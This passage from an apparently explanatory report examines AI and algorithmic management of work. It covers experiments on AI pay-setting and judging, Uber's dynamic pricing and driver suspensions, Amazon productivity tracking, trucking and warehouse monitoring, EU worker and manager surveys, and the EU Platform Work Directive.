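| Human with AI advice | 31% | 26 cents | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.08) |
| AI applying rules | 1% | 18 cents | −0.07 (−0.20 to 0.05) |
| AI trained on video ratings | 1% | 11 cents | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) |

The rule-based AI paid about 40 percent less than the human managers. Its workers nonetheless found their treatment just as fair on average, and their motivation didn't clearly fall. People with a human manager felt much more fairly treated when their rating matched or beat the one they had given themselves, but this difference was less than half as large under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating less personally from a machine because they don't suspect it of disrespect. When a human delivered ratings with the AI's advice, workers reacted much as they did to a human alone. The paper warns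 of "silent exploitation", because workers underpaid by an AI may not feel the resentment that helps stop a human boss from paying too little.

The 40 percent figure applies only to the bonus, and every worker also received a flat $7.80 for taking part. Over three attempts, a worker under the rule-based AI made about 33 cents less than one under a human manager, or roughly 4 percent of total earnings. Few people would get angry about a difference that small, whether a person or an AI had decided it.

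No one in the experiment experienced a pay cut either. Each worker had the same kind of manager throughout and couldn't talk to the others, so those under the AI couldn't learn that human managers paid more. They could only compare their ratings with their own opinion of their skill. Workers would have averaged about 28 cents an attempt if paid according to the ratings they gave themselves, almost exactly what the human managers paid. Those managers also had no reason to pay less, because they earned a fixed 50 cents a round whatever they awarded. Human managers with a budget to protect might have paid closer to what the AI did.

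The second AI cut bonuses by about 60 percent, and both fairness ratings and motivation fell. But the two estimates for motivation are close together and their ranges overlap, so the first AI may also have lowered motivation by too little for the study to detect. The two programs also judged workers differently, which could have mattered as much as the money. The results therefore don't establish that workers have a breaking point between 40 and 60 percent. The study also measured motivation with four questions about enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice, rather than by how many pickaxes people made.

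### When the work is a matter of taste

A program can check whether a pickaxe is finished and time each step of making it. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) tested a more subjective task in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*. In the summer of 2025, they asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank. They told some volunteers that a group of people would judge the message and others that an AI would. They also offered some volunteers a cent for every point their message scored out of 100, plus $10 for each of the 20 best messages.

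Among people who could earn money, those expecting an AI judge spent 23 seconds less on their message. Among those who couldn't, the difference was about 7 seconds, which could have been chance. Volunteers who cared less about food shortages wrote for 36 to 40 seconds less (12 to 14 percent) when they expected an AI judge, whether or not they could earn money. Those who cared more wrote for just as long when they expected an AI judge.

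Paying for quality got people to work 42 seconds longer when humans were judging and 26 seconds longer when an AI was. Volunteers thought the AI was less fair and less transparent, but their doubt that it could recognise a good message best explained the smaller increase in effort. Trying hard seemed less likely to be rewarded, as it does when software gets diligent workers fired by mistake.

The researchers tried to fix this by truthfully telling one group that the AI had instructions to judge how sympathetic, moving and relatable a message was. These volunteers did believe that the AI gave more weight to emotion, but they didn't trust it more or work harder.

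An employer might not mind the loss much, because writing time was only loosely related to quality. Human readers scored messages written for an AI judge about 2 points lower out of 100, but only in the unpaid group, and the evidence for that difference was weak. The loss could be larger in work where effort matters more. It could also shrink as people get used to better AI, because most of it appeared before volunteers had received any ratings and so reflects what they expected of a machine in 2025.

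The two experiments suggest that an AI can manage workers more easily when it can count some part of their work. Workers may accept a harsh score if they can see roughly what went into it, but put in less effort if they think the score is guesswork. The experiments also differed in pay, participants and how they measured effort, so this explanation for their different results is still a guess.

### Older experiments with simpler machines

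Before these studies, the usual finding was that people dislike AI managers in principle but work with them in practice. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between attitudes and behaviour. The finding comes from two separate studies in one paper, *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024).

In a survey of 488 people in the UK, 66 percent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, but only about a third disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. In an experiment, 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, filled in a long personality test. They could earn a $1.30 bonus if their manager, either a researcher or an algorithm, judged that they had taken it seriously. About 64 percent of workers took the test seriously under each type of manager, and the two groups reported similar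 motivation.

The "AI manager" in this experiment was a short script that checked for three signs of carelessness, such as giving nearly the same answer to everything. The researcher applied the same three rules, so the experiment shows that the label made little difference when nothing else changed. It doesn't show that people overcame a dislike, because the people who disapproved in the survey weren't the people who did the test.

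Dong and colleagues also deliberately gave the wrong verdict to half of the workers who came back the next day. Serious workers who lost their bonus thought this was unfair, to about the same degree whether an algorithm or a researcher was responsible. In the Minecraft experiment, by contrast, bad news caused less resentment when it came from the rule-based AI. The results might differ because the bonus was larger in Dong's study and the verdict was plainly wrong.

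Other experiments found more resistance. Schlund and Zitek reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024) that people felt less free and pushed back more when an algorithm, rather than a person, monitored them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review five studies in which Jago and colleagues found that people felt they had lower status under an algorithmic manager, apparently because it implied that their work was simple. One of these managers ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model far weaker than current ones. Granulo and colleagues found that people working under algorithms helped their coworkers less, which an employer tracking individual output could easily miss.

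However, in their review of earlier work, Dong and colleagues cite field experiments by Bai and colleagues (2020) in which workers were more productive when software assigned their tasks. People seem to value a machine's consistency most when they expect a human boss to be biased.

### What a short task leaves out

Participants in an online experiment can close the browser and lose a few dollars at most, so dismissal is almost no threat to them. A Nairobi driver, by comparison, had $442 at stake. Experiments with AI managers therefore provide very little evidence about what such a manager could extract from someone who needs the job, and they probably understate its control over that person.

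These studies are also too short to detect gradual changes. In Nairobi, the extra hours rose from 0.98 a day in the third month to 1.47 in the sixth, so a study that stopped after three months would have underestimated the sixth-month effect by a third. Owners may have needed time to learn what they could ask for.

But an employer's control can also weaken over time. Forty minutes isn't long enough to learn how a rating system works and start gaming it, or to find out that a friend under a different manager earns more. Workers in the Minecraft study couldn't compare experiences or organise, and a person may tolerate a harsh score from a stranger's program for an afternoon but not for a year. In these respects, the experiments overstate how easily people accept AI management.

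Consent is even harder to judge. About a third of the people whom Abel and colleagues asked to help with the food-bank task declined, so everyone who took part had chosen to. On Mechanical Turk, 74 percent of workers returned for the second day under the algorithm, similar to the 70 percent who returned under the researcher. This is some evidence that people don't avoid working under an algorithm, though they returned before learning whether they had earned the bonus. In an ordinary job, the employer decides whether to bring in the software, and workers may stay only because they have no better option.

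The researchers also designed the AI managers and set the pay scales themselves, so their experiments can show what workers put up with but not what employers would do with the same tools. The Kenyan owners did have to decide how to use their app. Half of them checked it every day, and the owners used it to get longer hours and fewer repairs while leaving the contract terms almost unchanged.

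## Records from workplaces already managed by software

The minibus owners in Nairobi learned much more about their drivers' work but barely changed the terms of pay. Uber also has detailed records of its drivers' work, and in Britain it changed the terms of pay completely.

### Dynamic pay at Uber

Uber used to price a British trip by its distance and duration and keep a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors it doesn't disclose. A driver might earn £15 from one £20 fare and £11 from another. Drivers can't easily check how much Uber kept, because it removed passengers' fares from their weekly statements and forbids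 them to ask passengers what they paid. Uber's *Upfront Fares*, a page for American drivers, presents a similar system as more transparent because drivers see the estimated pay and the destination before they accept a trip.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) obtained the missing figures for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* through data protection law, which lets people demand the records a company holds on them. The study covers 258 British drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

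Drivers' average pay for all the time they were logged in and available fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Uber counts only the time spent on a trip or driving to a pickup, and on that measure pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Drivers pay for fuel, insurance and repairs out of these amounts. Together, the two measures imply that drivers were on a job for about 60 percent of their logged-in time before the change and 53 percent after it. About four-fifths of the drop in hourly pay therefore came from extra waiting, which Uber doesn't pay for, and the rest came from lower pay on the jobs themselves.

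Uber said its cut had stayed stable, and the average across trips was still 25 percent, but the median rose from 25 to 29 percent. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on others. It also took a higher percentage of more expensive fares, which the average doesn't reflect because it counts every trip equally. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25 percent, but it has kept £17 out of £50, or 34 percent.

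Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before deducting its other costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. The lower figure is an imperfect baseline because it covers January 2020 to February 2022, when the pandemic disrupted demand. Unlike the study, Uber subtracts passenger discounts before calculating its cut.

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 21 earned more per hour after the change and 93 earned less. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and neither hours worked nor years of experience explained the difference.

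A change in the pay formula made what drivers had learned obsolete for a while, even though economists worry more about software copying what workers know. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it. Training on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but training on trips from 2022 was worse than useless for predicting pay in 2023. By 2024 the previous year's trips worked again, so drivers could presumably relearn which jobs were worth taking.

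The drivers in the study had volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most of its 100,000 British drivers. The study also had no comparison group. Drivers complained that Uber had recruited thousands of newcomers. Most of the loss came from waiting, so an influx of drivers could explain a lot of it under any pricing system.

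Worker Info Exchange's international arm sued Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026 on behalf of drivers in seven countries. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026), the consultancy Oxera estimated that affected drivers had lost £5,300 a year in Britain since 2021 and €7,500 a year in the Netherlands since 2022. The group suing Uber commissioned these estimates, and the British estimate starts two years before dynamic pricing reached London, so it may include the effect of other changes. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026) reports that Uber categorically rejected the allegations.

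### Does each driver have a personal price?

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, claims that platforms pay different people differently for the same work. This is a stronger claim than that pay varies from trip to trip, which can happen even when every driver is treated alike. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) argues that companies can use data on each worker's behaviour to offer perhaps no more than that worker will accept. In Marketplace's *How ride hail companies use data to pay drivers less* (2023), she described two people doing identical work at the same moment for very different pay. Economists expect an employer to set wages individually in this way if it can estimate the lowest pay each packer will accept.

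In the best-known example, two brothers opened their Uber apps in the same room. Uber showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one of them slightly more, according to Michigan Public (2023). They could only guess why. Comparing two phones on one afternoon isn't enough to tell whether Uber personalized their pay or the difference came from slightly different trips or random variation.

An Uber spokesperson called it "categorically false" to suggest that the company sets individual prices from drivers' personal data, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*. Uber also says that it doesn't use ratings or individual traits to match drivers to trips.

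Drivers' past refusals provide a way to test this. A driver who turns down many offers seems to need more money to accept one, so a company that personalised pay would have reason to offer him more (Kala, 2025). In Binns and colleagues' data, the drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of their offers, the opposite of what this theory predicts. That doesn't refute Dubal, because anyone who gets better offers will accept more of them. Pay varied more between drivers after the change, but nobody outside Uber has shown that this happened because Uber estimated each driver's minimum.

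The evidence on discipline is firmer. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026 for letting software suspend drivers without a human decision. The authority acted on complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Drivers could be suspended temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently for persistently low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practices the authority objected to but is appealing. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

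### From the scanner to the warning

An Amazon warehouse worker's scanner records each item and the time it was scanned. Dividing items by hours gives the worker's rate, and the gaps between scans give idle time. The French regulator objected to the flag for ten idle minutes, to an indicator that recorded pauses of one to ten minutes, and to another that flagged workers for scanning too fast, meaning less than 1.25 seconds after the previous item.

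Amazon then compares the rate with its expectation, which it says depends on what the site's team achieves. So when most of a team speeds up, the slowest members can fall behind without slowing down.

Software can also automate dismissal. Lecher (2019), in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, published documents in which Amazon's lawyers described a system that generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon's Baltimore warehouse had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon answered that supervisors could override the system and that the company coached people who fell short. Even with an override, a dismissal goes ahead if a busy supervisor does nothing, which would not happen if a supervisor had to decide on each one.

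It is harder to establish whether this pace injures people. Amazon prefers to compare itself with the largest US warehouses, which have an average injury rate of 5.4 per 100, but it employs nearly 80 percent of the workers in that group. If those employees are injured at Amazon's overall rate of 6.54 per 100, the other workers' rate would have to be about 1 per 100 to produce that average, which is implausibly low for warehouse work. Either Amazon's largest buildings are safer than its others, or the figures measure different things.

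Amazon also points out that its injury rate has fallen since 2019. It kept its scanners and productivity measures throughout, so other factors must also affect the rate. The 2020 halt to discipline for slow work is still the closest thing to a test, and Amazon disputes its own team's finding that the halt reduced the risk of injury.

### Computers in the cab

American trucking companies began putting computers in their trucks in the late 1980s. The simplest models stored speed and engine data for the company to read later, while more advanced ones sent the truck's position to a dispatcher and carried messages both ways. Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, estimated that by 1997 advanced computers had raised the use of trucks that had them by 13 percent, and of the industry's whole fleet by 3 percent. A dispatcher who knows where a truck is can find it a load for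 the return trip, so the company can earn more from the same truck even if the driver was never shirking.

These computers also affected who owned the trucks. A driver who owns his truck takes care of it without supervision, just as the café manager in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model learns more about her customers if she owns the ovens. A company that can check how he drove has less reason to let him own the truck. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that drivers became less likely to own their trucks as on-board computers spread, especially on long hauls.

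Monitoring can make driving safer when someone uses it to coach drivers. Hickman and Hanowski (2011), in *Use of a Video Monitoring Approach to Reduce At-Risk Driving Behaviors*, studied two companies that put cameras in their trucks and had managers discuss the recordings with drivers. Risky events fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other, compared with the same drivers' earlier driving.

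Electronic logs for truckers have had less encouraging results. US rules limit most truckers to 11 hours of driving in a shift. Paper logs were easy to falsify, so since December 2017 the government has required devices that record driving time automatically. The devices can protect drivers from bosses who want them to keep going. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that drivers quickly began to obey the limits, but it found no sign of fewer accidents. Drivers at small companies committed more offences such as speeding, apparently to make up for lost time.

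Levy (2022) argues in *Data Driven*, a book about truckers and surveillance, that the logs don't address the cause of the problem. Most companies pay by the mile, so a driver earns little or nothing while he waits at a loading dock. Recording his hours exactly doesn't require anyone to pay him for them.

### Sensors in a German warehouse

Workers can lose influence even when managers don't set out to watch them. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) describes a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees that had bought a system for analysing manual work. Workers wore sensors for two weeks, and engineers placed more sensors around the building. AI sorted the readings into movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and the software mapped where people waited, walked too far or worked in awkward positions. Engineers had never had such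 detailed data on what people actually did, because traditional time studies relied on standard times for basic movements.

German companies need the approval of an elected works council to introduce technology that could monitor performance. This council and the company agreed that participation would be voluntary, the data would be anonymous and nobody would take measurements during breaks. They also ruled out real-time monitoring, which the software could do, and management promised not to cut jobs. The engineers proposed shorter walking routes, new packaging machines and shelves that required less bending.

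At first the company depended on its workers' cooperation. The engineers needed them to report faulty machines and delays, and workers who distrusted the system could spoil the data by removing sensors or slowing down. Some called themselves "lab rats". The workers went along mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, and few understood what the measurements were for.

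Once the engineers had the data, they no longer needed the workers' help to work out improvements. They went through hundreds of charts and did it with local managers. As Braverman would have expected, planning moved away from the people doing the work, although nobody was monitoring them individually. Krzywdzinski and colleagues couldn't find any customer of the software firm that used the system to give workers more say.

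It is less clear how much say these workers had before the software. The company didn't hold workshops where workers and managers solved problems together, so the software may only have made it easier to keep excluding workers. The researchers also formally interviewed managers, engineers and data scientists, but spoke to workers only informally, during a two-day visit.

### When the AI's answer is the default

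In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about software that recommends or makes decisions. Some of it used AI, and some may have only followed rules. Doctors in the study still made the final decisions. Bank staff had to explain loan refusals that they hadn't made and often didn't understand. Only five people worked where the software acted as something like a manager: two crew members at chains, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply-chain analyst.

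For these five, only departing from the software needed an explanation. The recruiting director's team could overrule a recommendation, yet "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A right to override may be of little use if people face social disapproval for using it.

One crew member couldn't tell why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar, or whether speed mattered. When someone came in to check that staff were following the system, the staff followed it for a while and then went back to doing what they preferred. The supply-chain analyst objected that people who ignore the system cause trouble for everyone else. He had a point, since when one person ignores a schedule, a colleague can end up with a worse shift.

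The recruiting director and marketing manager have authority over other people, so in these two cases the software limited managers' own discretion. Five interviews are too few to show how often this happens.

### Workers and employers fight back

Ignoring a schedule or leaving off a sensor helps one person for a day, but workers can achieve more by acting together. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together, waiting for the apparent shortage to push up fares, and then logging back in.

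Other workers pool their records. Shipt Calculator let delivery workers share pay data after the company Shipt changed its algorithm, and the data showed that the change had raised some people's pay and lowered others'. FairFare uses pooled records to estimate Uber's cut in the United States. Players in the Minecraft experiment couldn't find out that people with a human manager earned more, but tools like these give workers that kind of information.

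Data protection law can help where companies refuse to share information. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand its decisions. When Uber failed to comply, the court ordered it to pay €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

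Workers who resist the software may also unintentionally make it better at controlling them, a possibility raised by *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026), a study based on interviews with 37 managers at digital platforms. Drivers who log off together leave a pattern in the data, and engineers who notice it can change the pricing so that the tactic stops working. Sharing pay records is less vulnerable to this because it doesn't depend on a flaw that the company can fix.

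Employers use technology against organised workers as well. In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. In all three, employers watched organisers, kept workers apart, bombarded them with the employer's message and replaced strikers. During a 2024 strike by graduate workers at Boston University, a dean suggested that professors could use generative AI to give students feedback or lead discussions. The university later said it didn't believe AI could replace its teaching assistants.

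Reiber and colleagues chose campaigns in which technology was already known to have mattered, so they can't say how common the tactics are. They didn't seek out the employers' side, and Reiber had helped to organise the Boston University union. One of their examples suggests that more automation doesn't always favour the employer. After an automated system denied workers accommodations they needed, Amazon switched to human review, which made a union seem less necessary.

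### What AI adds to older software

Much of this control would work without AI, as Amazon's timers do. Trucking companies were already tracking their vehicles in the 1990s. At Uber, longer waits account for most of the fall in hourly pay. A platform that doesn't pay for waiting can recruit more drivers at little cost to itself, whatever formula it uses for fares. Dynamic pricing may have lengthened the waits by deterring passengers, but Binns and colleagues couldn't isolate its effect.

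AI matters more where work was previously hard to measure. No engineer with a stopwatch could have recorded every bend and lift in the German warehouse for two weeks. AI also lets a company price each trip on many factors at once, which makes it harder for a driver to tell whether an offer is fair or someone else is getting more. But part of that secrecy is Uber's choice, because it could tell drivers what passengers paid without giving up any of its software.

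Language models could take over more of the management work that is done by talking to people. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes managers who are starting to train AI stand-ins on their own messages so that the stand-ins can attend meetings and answer staff. In workshops, 23 managers and workers imagined how this might go. They expected to save time but worried about trust and who would be accountable. Neither group had much experience with such software, so their answers are evidence of what people fear rather than of what it does.

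Workers' power to refuse still makes a large difference to how an employer uses the technology. The German company had software that could follow each person in real time, but the works council blocked that use. Uber's British drivers had no such veto. One of them told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option."

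## Surveys across countries, and what laws and unions change

The German warehouse and Uber's British drivers are only two cases, too few to show whether workers with more say are generally controlled less. Surveys cover far more workplaces, but they produce conflicting estimates of how common algorithmic management is.

### What managers report

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, and published the results in 2025. It asked whether their firms provided any of 15 kinds of software. Four instruct workers, for example by allocating shifts or tasks. Seven monitor things such as speed, location, fatigue or the tone of a phone call. The other four set targets, reward or sanction performance, or keep a leaderboard.

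In the United States, 90 percent of managers said their firm had at least one of these tools, and 76 percent said it had ten or more. In the four European countries, an average of 79 percent said their firm had at least one, and firms usually had three to five. In Japan, 40 percent said their firm had at least one, and firms most often had just one. European firms were about twice as likely to use software to instruct workers (69 percent) or monitor them (67 percent) as to evaluate them (35 percent). *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by the OECD's trade union advisory committee (TUAC), highlights that 55 percent of American firms monitor workers' conversations.

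Sixty percent of managers said the software improved their decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. But nearly two-thirds of those using it saw at least one problem. Twenty-eight percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27 percent said they couldn't follow the software's logic, and 27 percent said it didn't adequately protect workers' health. American managers commonly thought it made decisions less biased, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no change or more bias. The survey recorded managers' opinions of their own decisions and had no independent measure of those decisions.

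### What workers report

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre put similar questions to workers. Its AIM-WORK survey reached 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries between October 2024 and January 2025, by calling randomly generated mobile numbers. Interviewers asked whether "automatic" systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things in the workplace that managers typically do. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, give the answers for employees:

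| What the software does | EU | Finland | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets shifts or hours | 24% | 28% | 23% | 27% | 32% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% | 35% | 22% | 40% | 30% |
| Awards points or prizes | 13% | 8% | 12% | 10% | 21% |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% | 7% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Gives instructions workers must follow | 10% | 4% | 7% | 18% | 13% |
| Can cancel shifts over low scores | 7% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 16% |
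| Sets the pace of work | 5% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 7% |
| Allocates work by customer ratings | 4% | 2% | 3% | 6% | 6% |

Monitoring was more common than any of these. Employers digitally recorded the hours of 37 percent of workers and watched 14 percent through cameras, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025).

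### Why the numbers are so far apart

In Germany, 78 percent of managers said their firm used algorithmic management, but 23 percent of workers said software set their hours. Both figures could be right, because managers were describing their whole firm and workers were describing their own jobs. A company that uses scheduling software for 50 call-centre workers counts as an adopter, even if its other 950 employees never encounter the software.

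A long list of tools also pushes the figure up. If each of the 15 tools were present in only a tenth of firms, independently of the others, the share of firms with at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent, which happens to be the European average. Real firms that buy one tool tend to buy others, so the effect is weaker, but it is still easy for a firm to have at least one of the 15. The OECD also counts software that collects data about workers and does nothing further with it, and acknowledges that its high rates come from this broad definition. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object that such a count puts a firm with digital timesheets in the same category as one that combines intrusive surveillance with automated orders and scores.

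Workers' answers, by contrast, miss software that only a supervisor sees, such as an automated ranking used to assign the good shifts.

Even two surveys of workers can differ a lot. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that in the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 19 percent of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance at least to some extent. The figures were 18 percent for allocating tasks and 10 percent for determining hours. The first two figures are close to what one would expect from AIM-WORK, but AIM-WORK's figure for hours is more than twice as high. The AIM-WORK question mentioned hours allocated "via a digital device such as a computer, tablet, smartphone or app", so someone whose boss writes the rota by hand and posts it in an app might well have said yes.

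The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) puts workers' exposure at 42.3 percent and says it could reach 55.5 percent in the medium term. Official estimates of the total vary widely, so figures for a single practice, such as software that cancels shifts, are more informative.

### People who work entirely online

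The highest rates are among people who find and do their work through online platforms, such as software developers, translators and online teachers. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 of them in 15 EU countries. According to Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), 78 percent had their time tracked, 67 percent had their communications monitored, and 53 percent were monitored through screenshots or keystroke logging. Between 20 and 27 percent worked through platforms that suspend or remove people immediately for substandard work.

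Eurofound classifies 43 percent of the respondents as working under "comprehensive control", which combines heavy surveillance, points and rankings, little choice of tasks, and penalties. Only 14 percent had something close to ordinary freelancing. More than half of the software developers were under comprehensive control, which is some evidence against the idea that complex work is hard to manage by software. Eurofound suggests that platforms do this by splitting professional work into small tasks that a program can check.

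Screen monitoring affected 38 percent of workers aged 50 to 65, compared with 57 percent of those under 35. Eurofound thinks experience and an established reputation let older workers choose less intrusive platforms. If so, having good alternatives protects workers from close control as well as from low pay.

The researchers used a convenience sample, recruiting people they could reach instead of drawing names at random, so the percentages may not hold for online platform workers in general.

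### Less discretion and more stress

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the AIM-WORK data to compare individual algorithmic management practices. Overall, workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, found it harder to take breaks and reported more stress. Lost discretion and more intense work were most strongly linked to software that directed how people carried out a task or how fast they worked. Workers under several practices tended to be worse off than those under one.

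About 2 percent of EU workers are subject to some form of everything AIM-WORK covered: location tracking, computer monitoring, automated direction and automated evaluation. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that these workers' stress was 0.21 standard deviations above the average and their autonomy 0.27 below it. These differences are noticeable but not enormous. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical member of this group would be at about the 58th percentile for stress and the 40th for autonomy.

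Another 7 percent, many of them in transport and industry, combine physical tracking with automated direction, and their conditions are also worse than average. But the 9 percent who combine computer monitoring with automated evaluation, mostly in offices, have roughly average conditions and somewhat better pay. Office monitoring may do less harm, or the workers subject to it may have had better jobs to begin with.

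The same uncertainty about cause affects all of these findings. Sixty percent of lorry drivers work in vehicles with tracking systems, but they also work at night, far from colleagues, on schedules that depend on customers, so they would have little freedom over their hours even without software. An employer might also install monitoring because a workplace is already in trouble, and a survey that questions people only once can't show which came first. Across all employees, the correlation between automated direction and autonomy is only −0.04, so one accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in the other. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues expect that accounting for occupation and sector may weaken such links further.

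The comparison group also matters. The 6 percent of workers who use no digital tools have little autonomy and the lowest pay of any group, but also the least stress. A packer in that group who started using a scanner might be under much more pressure without losing much autonomy.

Eurofound's analysis of the 2024 survey found that performance monitoring had the most consistent links with poor health and well-being. Among people in already stressful jobs, those under such monitoring were more exhausted and had more conflict between work and family. Automated task allocation neither helped nor hurt them, and there was weak evidence that automated scheduling helped a little. That benefit could come from having a predictable rota, which a person could also draw up.

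### Do institutions restrain control?

The best evidence that laws and unions make a difference comes from comparing regions. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another AIM-WORK paper, found that the software was linked to lost autonomy and more intense work almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western Europe, job quality was generally about the same with or without the software. The paper attributes this difference to labour market institutions, such as employment law and workers' representation.

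Germany fits this explanation. Countries with a lot of manufacturing tend to have many workers under both physical tracking and automated direction, but Germany has few. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite case studies in which works councils limited what employers could do.

Institutions may affect how employers use software more than whether they use it. In Finland, software allocates tasks to 35 percent of workers, far above the EU average, but only 1 percent could lose shifts over a low score, compared with 16 percent in Spain, where many people have temporary contracts. Finnish employers seem to use the software mostly to organise work, while Spanish employers are likelier to use it to threaten people as well. This is a guess from two countries that also differ in industries, wages and much else.

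Other results fit less well. After accounting for country, sector, occupation and firm size, workers with a union in the workplace reported slightly more algorithmic management practices than other workers (0.07 more, against an average of about one). Unions may recruit best where control is already tight, make their members more aware of the software, or accept it in return for better terms.

A low rate doesn't prove that workers are well protected, either. Greece has the least algorithmic management in the EU, with software setting hours for 10 percent of workers and allocating tasks to 7 percent. This is most likely because Greek firms have less software. The OECD gives the same explanation for Japan.

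Managers whose firms had not adopted any tools gave cost as the main reason in every country. The second reason was resistance from staff in Japan and the four European countries, but a lack of skills in the United States. Staff outside the United States seem to have kept some software out, or at least their managers think so.

### What works councils and unions can block

A German works council has a say over monitoring technology, but if it and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. So a council can delay a system and win conditions on it, but it can't count on keeping the system out permanently. Many smaller companies have no works council.

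Unions elsewhere have to bargain for such limits. In the United States, the Teamsters' 2023 contract with the parcel company UPS bars it from firing a driver based solely on GPS data, except for dishonesty. In terms of the no-shirking wage, UPS can still raise its chance of detecting a slow driver, but detection alone no longer gets him fired. This makes the software less useful for discipline, though it is still as useful for planning routes.

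Consultation is weaker than either of these, because an employer can consult workers and still go ahead over their objections. In the OECD survey, almost two-thirds of firms reportedly consulted workers or their representatives about the software.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a platform controls how someone works, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Employees can claim a minimum wage, sick pay and paid leave, which freelancers usually can't.

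The directive also regulates the software, and these rules protect genuine freelancers too. Simet and Bacciarelli explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and give workers a private channel to talk to each other. They may not monitor private conversations or process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. Workers can demand an explanation of a significant automated decision and have a person review the decision.

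Only four EU countries, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the deadline to put the directive into law, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had put parts of it into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken protections workers already have.

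The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive. Until the new national laws arrive, couriers in most of the EU depend on older rules, including the data protection law that Dutch regulators used against Uber, and on any existing national laws. Eurofound lists Belgium, Croatia, Greece, Malta, Portugal and Spain as countries that had already legislated on platforms' algorithms.

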